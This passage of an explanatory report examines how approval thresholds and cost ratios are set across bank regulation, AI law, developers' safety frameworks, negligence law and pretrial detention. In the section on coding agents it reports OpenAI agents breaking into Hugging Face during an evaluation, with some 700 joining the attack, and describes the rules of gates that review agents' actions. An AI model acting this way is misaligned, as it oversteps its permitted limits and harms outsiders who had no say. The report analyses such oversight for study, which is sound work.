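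The board or its risk committee must review and approve the statement at least once a year. Risk staff who are independent of the business lines report to the board at least quarterly on whether the bank is within its appetite. The bank must also have a procedure for deciding when to tell the OCC that it has breached a limit, and must explain in writing how it will fix the breach. Appendix D doesn't require the bank to publish any of this.

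A limit based on earnings can easily miss the harm a gate does to customers. Suppose a bank that earns $5 billion a year has a fraud gate that wrongly declines 200,000 honest payments a month. If each one costs the bank $5 in lost profit, the bank loses $12 million a year, or 0.24% of earnings. Few boards would set an earnings limit low enough for that loss to breach it. The loss also leaves out the harm to the customers, some of whom may have been trying to pay for medicine.

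The heightened standards may soon cover far fewer banks. In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC (2026) list of final rules did not include the change in early September 2026.

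### When a bank regulator can object

Reputation used to give examiners a further reason to object to how a bank treated its customers. If a gate kept declining one group of people and newspapers reported it, an examiner could treat the bad publicity as a risk to the bank. In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) ended this practice. Their rule, published by the FDIC, bars both agencies from criticising a bank over public perception unless the reason is clearly and directly related to the bank's financial or operational condition. It also removes reputation from the list of risks in Appendix D. The rule took effect on 9 June, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026).

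The agencies were mainly concerned about regulators who pressed banks to drop customers because of the customers' politics or lawful but unpopular businesses. The change still affects ordinary supervision. Over about ten years, some 17% of the OCC's "matters requiring attention", its formal criticisms of banks, listed reputation as a concern, but it was the primary concern in only about 1%, so examiners usually had another reason to object. Banks may still consider their reputation when they set their risk appetite because, as Goodwin (2026) explains, the rule restricts only regulators.

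In August, the two agencies also narrowed the grounds for formal criticism in general. Under the rule described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an examiner can issue a matter requiring attention only if the bank has broken a banking or banking-related law, or has departed from generally accepted standards of prudence in a way that has materially harmed its finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. For anything less, the examiner can offer only an informal "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. The rule has applied since 2 November, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the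 law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

A regulator can therefore object to a bank's risk appetite if it endangers the bank. If a bank sets $R$ at 2 for loan applications and approves so many bad loans that its capital is at risk, an examiner could require changes. But if the bank sets $R$ at 500 and turns away thousands of people who would have repaid, the examiner would need to show material harm to the bank's finances or a breach of the law, such as unlawful discrimination. Supervisors are better placed to correct a ratio that is too low than one that is too high. This is sensible for an agency whose job is to keep banks solvent, but it leaves most false rejections to other bodies.

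### Guidance on models

Bank regulators also have guidance on banks' models, including the statistical models behind fraud and credit gates. For 15 years the main document was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued together. In its copy, the OCC (2011) told directors to ensure that model risk was "within their tolerance". It also told banks to adjust or rebuild a model whose results consistently fell outside "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". Each bank chose its own thresholds, and the guidance suggested no values.

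On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on behalf of all three agencies. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of comparing a model's results with the bank's own thresholds, but it no longer mentions the directors' tolerance. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to an unsafe practice or a violation of law.

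The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". It is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's statistical fraud score but not a language model that approves a coding agent's commands. The regulators say only that the bank's ordinary risk management should determine the right controls for such a model.

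Aldridge and Krawciw argue that guidance in the SR 11-7 tradition was already a poor fit for these systems. It relies on a model behaving the same way from one review to the next, while an agent that keeps retraining can drift from what the reviewers approved. In their LinkedIn poll, 88% of the finance professionals who responded reported having no working governance framework for agentic AI, but the respondents were self-selected, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for the industry.

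### AI rules on acceptable risk

The best-known American document on AI risk, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, which it defines as their readiness to bear risk to achieve their objectives. They should then check that the risk remaining in a system doesn't exceed that tolerance. NIST sets no level itself, because it thinks acceptable risk depends on the context and the use. This is reasonable for a document that covers both film recommendations and medical devices, but it means an organisation can follow the framework with almost any tolerance.

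Under Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must reduce its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them. The Act doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the duty falls on the provider, so in practice the provider makes the first judgement.

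The provider must document its risk management and show the documents to the authorities on request, but it doesn't have to publish them. National authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that presents a risk, even if the system complies with the Act, so they can in effect reject the provider's judgement.

The Act classes only some approval gates as high-risk. Its list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The list therefore normally covers a lender's automatic credit decision, but not a payment gate that screens for fraud or a gate for a coding agent's everyday commands.

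Article 9 also reverses what lenders usually mean by "risk". A bank's risk appetite statement covers loans that go bad, which are false approvals. Under Article 9, the risk is to an applicant's fundamental rights, and it comes mainly from wrongful or discriminatory refusals, which are false rejections. A European bank may therefore have one document that limits false approvals and another that limits false rejections, written by different teams and never compared.

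Under the original Act, Article 9 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date for a particular system depends on the text in force.

Separate duties cover the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, has the most explicit rules on acceptance criteria of any document discussed here. For each "systemic risk", such as help with building biological weapons, a developer defines measurable tiers, normally based on what the model can do. These include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether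 the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer shouldn't go ahead with the model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code. They choose their own tiers and must publish a summary of their framework only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict or recall a model.

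California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure instead. Developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds, so a developer with a lax framework complies if it publishes and follows it.

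SB 53 also covers only extreme events. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from an agent deleting a company's branches, or from a gate turning away thousands of honest customers, is far below that level.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have put an acceptance criterion in the law itself, for courts to interpret. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's approach.

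| Rule | Must a criterion exist? | Who sets it? | Must it be published? | Can a regulator reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB principles | Yes, where supervisors apply them | The board | No | National supervisors can challenge it |
| OCC heightened standards | Yes, for the largest banks | The board or its risk committee | No | Mainly if it threatens the bank's finances or breaks the law |
| US model guidance | No, but it assumes banks have thresholds | The bank | No | Not for ignoring the guidance alone |
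| NIST framework | No, it is voluntary | The organisation | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, for high-risk systems | The provider | No | Yes, by ordering changes or withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for developers that sign | The developer | A summary, where necessary | Yes, the Commission can require changes or restrict the model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, thresholds for catastrophic risk | The developer | Yes, with some redactions | No, but the state can penalise breaches |
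| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, much as in California | The developer | Yes, with some redactions | No, but the state can penalise breaches |

In every row, the organisation that takes the risk is the first to decide how much is acceptable. The rules differ mainly in whether anyone outside the organisation can see or overrule that decision.

### Developers' frameworks and the bills in Congress

The leading AI companies had safety frameworks before the law required them. These frameworks govern the release of a model, so they are acceptance criteria for a developer's highest-stakes approval decision.

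The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. Before releasing a model that reaches the High level, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group of safety staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI has since added safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

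Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way. It defines "critical capability levels", and a model that reaches one can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it now publishes reports that assess the overall risk from its models.

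All three companies set their own criteria and publish them, as California now requires. American regulators can't reject the criteria, though the European Commission could act against a model on the European market.

Words such as "adequate" and "sufficiently" leave much to the judgment of the people who apply them. The frameworks also cover the harm from releasing a dangerous model in much more detail than the loss from holding back a safe one, though that loss still influences decisions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One rationale is that holding back a model prevents less harm once a similar one is available elsewhere. In the terms used here, that lowers $C_{FA}$ and therefore $R$, but the framework doesn't specify by how much.

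Congress hasn't passed a law on these questions. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, the three main proposals before it on 4 December 2026 were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which would move the final judgement about acceptable risk from the company to the government. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

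### From a board's limit to an approval threshold

Suppose a company's board approves the statement "The gate may make at most 5 false approvals per 100,000 requests." Unlike most risk appetite statements, this one is short, numerical and easy to monitor, but an engineer would still need two more facts to set the gate's threshold.

The first is the share of requests that are harmful, $q$. If the gate misses a share $m$ of the harmful requests, its false approvals per request are $q \times m$. The board's limit therefore means

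$$m \le \frac{0.00005}{q}$$

The gate can miss 5% of harmful requests and still comply if 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, but only 0.5% if 1,000 are. If only one is harmful, it can approve every request and still comply.

The second fact is how well the gate separates harmful requests from safe ones. Suppose two gates give each request a risk score, and the scores of safe and harmful requests follow bell curves of the same width. The average harmful request scores 3 standard deviations above the average safe one with the weaker gate, and 4 with the sharper gate. Both gates are good by ordinary standards, since a random harmful request outscores a random safe one 98.3% of the time with the weaker gate and 99.8% with the sharper one.

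With 100 harmful requests per 100,000, the sharper gate has to catch 95% of them. The cutoff that does this is 1.64 standard deviations below the average harmful score, or 2.36 above the average safe score. Let $L$ be how many times as likely a harmful request is as a safe one to score exactly at the cutoff. The bell curves give $L = 4.14$. There are 999 safe requests for every harmful one, so the odds of harm at the cutoff are 4.14 to 999, or a probability of about 0.41%. That probability is the approval threshold, and the ratio it implies is

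$$R = \frac{1-q}{q\,L} = \frac{999}{4.14} \approx 241$$

The table repeats the calculation for both gates and three shares of harmful requests. Every row has exactly 5 false approvals per 100,000 requests.

| Harmful requests per 100,000 | Gate | Share of harmful requests it may miss | Approval threshold | False rejections per 100,000 | Implied $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Weaker | 50% | 0.89% | 135 | 111 |
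| 10 | Sharper | 50% | 23% | 3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | Weaker | 5% | 0.065% | 8,760 | 1,540 |
| 100 | Sharper | 5% | 0.41% | 925 | 241 |
| 1,000 | Weaker | 0.5% | 0.040% | 33,200 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | Sharper | 0.5% | 0.10% | 7,640 | 991 |

The same sentence can lead to a threshold anywhere from 0.04% to 23% and an implied ratio from about 3 to 2,500. The gate stops three safe requests in one row and a third of all safe requests in another. A director who pictured the sharper gate in a quiet month might be appalled by the weaker gate during an attack, though both comply exactly with the sentence.

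Because the board set a maximum, these ratios are also minimums. A company can always comply by being stricter, and a gate that rejects everything makes no false approvals. If the company's true ratio is 1,000, the sharper gate with 100 harmful requests should have a threshold of about 0.1%, well below the 0.41% that the limit allows, so the limit has no effect.

The limit can also tighten the gate when nobody's values have changed. Suppose attackers discover the service and harmful requests rise from 100 to 1,000 per 100,000. To stay within the limit, the sharper gate has to lower its threshold from 0.41% to 0.10%, which raises its false rejections from 925 to 7,640. A gate with a fixed cost ratio would keep its threshold and make more false approvals. If the board prefers the stricter response, for instance because a wave of failures could put the company out of business, it needs a limit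 rather than a fixed ratio.

A limit on the rate of false approvals does not, however, cap the total. If the company's agents go from making 100,000 requests a month to 10 million, the same limit allows 500 false approvals a month instead of 5. Agents can also split a task into more, smaller requests, which lowers the rate without preventing any harm. The FSB defines risk appetite as an aggregate, and a board that cares about the total should set a limit per month as well as per request.

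Checking compliance also takes a lot of data. If an auditor examines 100,000 requests and finds 4 false approvals, the gate appears to comply, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 per 100,000. Even if the auditor finds no false approvals, they must examine about 60,000 requests to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5 per 100,000.

The board could approve a cost ratio alongside the limit, but the two can conflict. Suppose it sets $R$ at 100 and has the sharper gate, with 100 harmful requests per 100,000. The ratio gives a threshold of 0.99%, which leads to about 7.7 false approvals and 500 false rejections. Meeting the limit would prevent 2.7 of those false approvals but add 425 false rejections, or about 157 for each false approval prevented. That is more than the 100 that $R$ allows, so the board also has to decide whether the limit or the ratio takes priority.

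## Whose losses are counted

A board that approves a cost ratio of 100 may have counted only the company's losses or everyone's. This choice can move the threshold as much as any disagreement about how bad an error is. People have standing if the constants include their losses, even if they don't know the gate exists.

### The firm's ratio and the social ratio

Let $C_{FA}$ and $C_{FR}$ be the total losses from the two errors, whoever bears them. Their ratio is the social cost ratio. If the firm that runs the gate bears a share $a$ of the harm from false approvals and a share $b$ of the harm from false rejections, its private ratio is

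$$R_{\text{private}} = \frac{a\,C_{FA}}{b\,C_{FR}} = \frac{a}{b} \times R_{\text{social}}$$

Suppose an agent edits records that several companies share. A harmful edit causes $100,000 in total losses, and blocking a harmless one wastes $1,000 of work. The social ratio is 100, so the threshold for approval is a 1/101, or 1.0%, risk of harm. If the firm that runs the agent bears a tenth of the damage and all of the wasted work, its own ratio is 10, and it approves edits with a risk of up to 1/11, or 9.1%.

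At a 5% risk, approving has an expected loss of $5,000, of which the firm bears $500. Blocking has an expected loss of $950, and the firm bears all of it. So the firm saves $450 on average by approving, and the other companies lose $4,500.

A payment gate can have the opposite fault. Suppose a missed fraud costs the firm $100, while a wrongly declined payment costs the customer $45, perhaps because they miss a train, and costs the firm $5 in profit. The social ratio, which counts both parties' losses, is 100/50, or 2, so the threshold for declining is a 33% risk of fraud. The firm's own ratio is 100/5, or 20, so its threshold is 4.8%. The firm will therefore decline a payment with a 10% risk of fraud, which saves it $5.50 on average but costs the customer an average of $40.50.

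A firm that bears a tenth of both losses has the right threshold, because $a/b$ is 1, but it has too little reason to improve the gate. In the earlier example, a human review that cost 5 was worth having with constants of 1,000 and 20, but not with this firm's constants of 100 and 2.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a lender one cost matrix and its applicants another, instead of adding their losses together. In one version of the applicants' matrix, every refusal is a loss. In the other, a refusal is a loss only if the applicant would have repaid.

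The difference between those versions is a question about standing. Take the German credit figures, where a default costs the lender 5 and a refused good customer costs it 1, and suppose a refusal costs the applicant 1 as well. If only good applicants' losses count, $C_{FR}$ is 2, $R$ is 2.5 and the threshold is 29%. If the would-be defaulter's loss counts too, refusing that person is no longer free. $C_{FA}$ falls to 4, $R$ to 2, and the threshold rises to 33%. (This leaves out the harm that an unpayable debt does to the borrower, which would push the threshold back down.)

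Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender can gain from giving applicants' losses more weight. Borrowers who repay come back with better scores, and under some conditions this outweighs what the lender gives up at first. But if the lender measures its loss by counting both kinds of error, the loss can also fall because applicants have become less creditworthy, so a lower private loss is not evidence that applicants are better off.

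### Negligence and the Hand formula

The law can raise $a$ by making a firm pay for the harm it does to others. Under negligence law, the firm pays if it behaved unreasonably. The best-known definition of "unreasonably" is the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is unreasonable if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the extra probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the harm. Jaeger (2025) explains in *The Hand Formula’s Unequal Inputs* that $L$ is the expected cost to society, so a stranger's loss counts as much as the firm's.

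If the precaution is to block an action, $B$ is $(1-p)\,C_{FR}$ and $PL$ is $p\,C_{FA}$. The formula then matches the rule for the approval threshold, with social constants. For an edit to the shared records with a 5% risk, $B$ is $950 and $PL$ is $5,000, so approving it would be negligent. A firm that expects to pay the full $100,000 whenever such an edit goes wrong has $a = 1$, and its own threshold falls to 1.0%.

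Followers of Kant reject this definition. They hold that people are free and equal and that nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent. The strictest versions of this view leave out $B$ altogether, so a firm couldn't defend a risky approval by showing how much work it saved.

Jaeger tested which view is closer to how ordinary people judge. In five experiments, 1,046 participants read short cases that stated $B$, $P$ and $L$ in plain language and then judged the defendant. They were harsher when $B$ was less than $PL$, as the formula predicts. But they were also harsher when $PL$ was larger, and especially when $P$ was larger, whether or not $B$ was less than $PL$. The effect remained even when participants read what the defendant should have done according to a cost-benefit analysis.

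These were written cases, not trials, but they suggest that jurors may not apply one cost ratio to every risk. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $100. A gate that minimises expected loss treats them alike, but a jury might well be harder on a firm that approved the 10% risk.

Negligence law works only if the victim finds out and sues. If one harm in a hundred leads to a payment, and the payment equals the harm, $a$ is 0.01. Courts can make up for this by adding punitive damages to compensation. Bambauer and Roth (2021), in *From Damage Caps to Decarceration*, cite a federal appeals court's explanation that someone caught half the time should pay double.

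The US Supreme Court has limited this remedy. In a case against the insurer State Farm, the plaintiffs argued for punitive damages of up to 50,000 times the harm because only one such case in 50,000 would lead to punishment, but the Court rejected the argument. According to Bambauer and Roth, punitive damages of more than about ten times compensation are now presumptively excessive. Including compensation, the total a firm pays is then at most about 11 times the harm in each case that leads to payment, so its payments can match the harm it causes only if at least one case in 11 does. If only one in a hundred does, $a$ is at most 0.11, and a firm with a social ratio of 100 acts on a ratio of about 11.

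A firm may also avoid paying for harm that is spread thinly over many people. If a gate wrongly declines 200,000 payments and causes each customer $5 of trouble, the total is $1 million, but few customers would hire a lawyer over $5. Class actions help only where the law and the firm's terms of service allow them. Other harm is too large for the firm to cover. A firm with $20 million can pay at most 2% of the loss from a billion-dollar accident, however strict the law is.

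### Ford's memo and the price of a life

Even when a victim's family wins, the award may be far below the value people place on avoiding the death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) compares awards with the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people accept for small risks. If workers get an extra $910 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death, 10,000 workers get $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this $9.1 million figure in 2015. It is about ten times a worker's lost earnings, which make up much of a typical court award. A firm that prices deaths by lost earnings therefore has an $a$ of roughly 0.1.

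The most notorious example is a 1970s Ford memo about fires after car crashes. The figures appear in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| Loss the change would prevent | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
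| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford's memo doesn't fit well with the popular story that the company found it cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn and pay their families than to fix the fuel tank. As Viscusi explains, the memo was about fires in rollovers, while the famous Pinto lawsuit was about a car hit from behind. Ford prepared it in response to a proposed safety regulation. The 12.5 million vehicles it covered were the whole industry's, not just Ford's.

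Ford's calculation did count the people who would burn to death, but it valued each death too low, at $200,000. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits exceed the cost if a death counts as more than about $690,000. Adjusted for inflation alone, $9.1 million in 2013 was worth about $1.7 million in 1973. People were also poorer then and would have paid less for safety, but the redesign could well have passed. Accounts differ on where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi traces it to court compensation for lost income, while others trace it to the federal road-safety regulator's 1972 estimate.

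It is also unclear how dangerous the Pinto was. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites figures collected by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, which show 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos and 7.3 per million small cars in general. A different analysis, of deaths in rear-end fires, found that the Pinto's rate was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into that comparison, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose fuel tank was at the front.

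The jury in the Pinto case awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to $3.5 million. Viscusi argues that verdicts like this taught carmakers not to write such analyses. In 2014 General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch, and an investigation found no economic assessment of the defect. Managers had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". Viscusi admits that the link between GM's conduct and earlier lawsuits is a hypothesis, but it should worry anyone who wants firms to write down their loss constants, because a written price for a stranger's loss can become the plaintiff's best evidence. He proposes legal protection for firms that do these analyses, since experiments with mock jurors suggest that doing them well doesn't protect firms enough.

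Fines did little to make up for the missing analysis. The regulator could fine General Motors at most $35 million for failing to report the switch. At $9.1 million per death, the 13 deaths documented at the time were a loss of $118 million, so the maximum fine was 30% of the loss. The administrator of the victims' fund later certified 50 deaths, a loss of $455 million, of which the maximum fine was 8%. The recall would have cost about $100 million, which is less than the value of the 13 lives but far more than the fine.

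### European duties and anti-discrimination law

The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

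Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but companies can't claim, and property and data used for work are mostly excluded. A stranger may have a claim if an agent wipes their family photos, but a research group has to rely on other law if the agent deletes its only copy of an experiment. Purely financial losses don't count either, so the directive offers little to someone whose payment a gate wrongly declined.

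Liability rules like these raise $a$ but barely change $b$, which can make a gate worse. Suppose a firm with a social ratio of 100 bears a tenth of both losses, so its threshold is 1.0%, the socially correct level. A strict liability rule then makes it pay for all the harm from false approvals, which raises its ratio to 1,000 and lowers its threshold to 0.1%. The gate now wrongly rejects more people because the firm still bears only a tenth of their losses.

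Impact assessments can document possible harm to both groups. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and some other users of high-risk systems to do a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, and what they will do if it happens, then report the results to a regulator. This duty has the same uncertain timetable as Article 9.

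A lender could do all of this without changing its threshold. Article 27 requires the lender to identify the harm to refused applicants, but not to quantify it or show that it affected the decision. As with Article 9, the duty normally doesn't cover fraud screening or ordinary coding agents.

Anti-discrimination law has more force because people can sue and win. It mainly addresses differences between groups, which can arise even when a model is not given any protected characteristic. Aldridge and Krawciw cite one study of US mortgages in which switching to a machine-learning model widened the differences in outcomes between and within racial and ethnic groups. In another, algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than comparable borrowers, though the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders.

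But a firm can remove a difference between groups without helping anyone. If a gate wrongly declines 10% of one group and 2% of another, the firm could wrongly decline 10% of both. A disparate-impact review of the cost matrix would then find nothing wrong, though $b$ would be as low as before. Enforcement also depends on politics. In April 2025, President Trump directed US federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent.

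### Outsiders in the rules for coding agents

Coding agents work on systems that other people use, so their gates need to account for other people's losses. The default rules for Claude Code include a group that Anthropic calls "Bypass review or affect others", which covers running production deployments and changing shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create. Anthropic designed the gate to catch, among other errors, an agent mistaking a shared system for a test system.

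These rules mostly protect the user's colleagues. Someone outside the organisation benefits when a rule happens to cover their case, such as the rule against using credentials the agent found by chance. Most rules also let the user authorise the action. That makes sense when the user bears the loss, but a user who says "delete that job" can't consent for the stranger who owns it.

OpenAI's summary lists four categories of action that its reviewing agent for Codex blocks: sending private data to untrusted places, probing for credentials, weakening security, and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. Blocking any of these could protect outsiders, but none of the categories mentions them. The documentation advises users who rewrite the policy to adapt it to their "individual risk profile", which is a sensible way to set $R$ for losses that fall on the user.

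Neither summary mentions harms such as flooding a small website with requests or publishing something false about a person. The underlying models may refuse to do these things because of their training, so people may still be protected where the gate's rules have a gap. But nobody can tell from the rules how much such a loss would count.

The test data have a similar bias. Anthropic took its 52 real harmful actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If an agent harmed an outsider and nobody inside the company noticed, the case would not be among the 52, so a gate's failure to stop it would not raise the published miss rate.

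In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face bore a loss even though it had no say in how tightly OpenAI confined the agents. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A successful suit would make OpenAI bear more of such losses in future. But Hugging Face is well known and a state government took up the case, whereas the owner of a small website might never learn whose agent had knocked it offline.

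### Jail or a burglary

Outsiders' losses are hard to price in money, and the people who set the constants may be inclined to discount them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson found a way to ask about such losses that avoids both problems. They studied the United States, where courts can jail unconvicted people to prevent future crimes. In this report's terms, releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime is a false approval, and jailing someone who wouldn't have committed one is a false rejection.

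Stevenson described the survey procedure on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first imagine being in jail and being a victim of crime, and list what would be hard about each. They then choose, for example, between a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who picks the month is offered a longer jail term in the next question. At the end, respondents say how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The last column below assumes that 30 days are 30 times as bad as one.

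| Crime | Time in jail that is equally bad (median answer) | Crimes a 30-day detention must prevent to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 |

Stevenson and Mayson report very similar answers across race, gender and social class. According to The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had, and their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

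The implied thresholds for detention are very high. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, detaining someone for a month is worthwhile only if they would be certain to commit such an assault if released, because the detention itself is sure to cause that much harm. For two weeks in jail, which would be half as bad, the threshold is 50%.

These thresholds depend on fully counting the suffering of detainees who would have committed the crime. If only the suffering of harmless detainees counted, a month's detention would be worthwhile above a 50% risk, and two weeks' detention above 33%. Stevenson and Mayson count every detainee because the law presumes them innocent and forbids punishing them before trial. They concede that many people feel differently about someone who has credibly threatened a victim.

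No risk tool identifies a group whose risk is near either threshold. In the highest-risk group of one widely used tool, 2.5% of people are rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court that jailed 200 of them for a month would expect to prevent five violent crimes. The Appeal calculates from the median answers that these detentions would do 40 times as much harm as they prevented. A judge who thinks such a detention is barely worthwhile therefore gives a detainee's suffering one-fortieth the weight of a victim's.

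Few judges would put it that way, and American law doesn't make them choose a number. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* reports finding no statute or court ruling that ties a numerical risk to a defined period. On the podcast, Stevenson says that when a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, it makes the news and can end the judge's career, but when a judge jails someone harmless, nobody can ever identify the mistake. The Philadelphia officials who valued a false alarm mainly by the expense of extra services had a similar blind spot.

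*Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* leaves murder, rape and domestic violence out of its survey, which is the survey's most serious gap. Almost anyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so asking how much jail time they would accept produces no useful number. But the omitted crimes are the ones judges fear most. If a murder counted as 500 months in jail, a 0.2% risk of one would justify a month's detention. The conclusion that almost nobody should be detained therefore depends on how rare such crimes are, even among people with high risk scores.

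Rearrest figures also miss unsolved crimes, as the homicide charges in Philadelphia did, but even doubling the 2.5% would leave it far below 50%. The survey leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods. Stevenson and Mayson expect both detention and crime to cause such harm, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

People may not be able to imagine jail or an assault well enough to compare them, though the agreement between those with and without such experience is reassuring. Other results are less uniform. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, by Stevenson, Mayson, Bambauer and Roth, reports that Bambauer and Roth used the same method and found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. It also gives the typical answer for robbery as one day rather than three, without explaining the difference.

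A payments firm could borrow the method and ask people whether they would rather have their card wrongly refused at a pharmacy or pay slightly higher prices all year because the shop let more fraud through. Respondents would have to picture themselves as the declined customer, who is usually absent when a risk team sets the constants. As with the jail question, the design counts everyone's losses equally from the start, so it can't persuade someone who thinks some people's losses should count for less.

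### Whether a dollar counts the same for everyone

Stevenson and Mayson avoided measuring harm in money because what a sum means to a person depends on how much money they have. Inquest points out that a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. If a firm sets $C_{FR}$ by what customers would pay to avoid a wrong decline, it gives more weight to harm to rich customers. Using lost profit has much the same effect, since the biggest spenders bring in the most profit.

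Economists sometimes correct for this with distributional weights, which multiply a person's money losses by

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{average income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\eta}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and at 1, it counts twice as much for someone with half the income. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses 1.3.

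Suppose a missed fraud costs $120, spread over people with average incomes, and a wrong decline costs any customer $10. The table shows the approval thresholds for customers with half and twice the average income.

| $\eta$ | Threshold at half the average income | Threshold at twice the average income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 14% | 4.0% |
| 1.3 | 17% | 3.3% |

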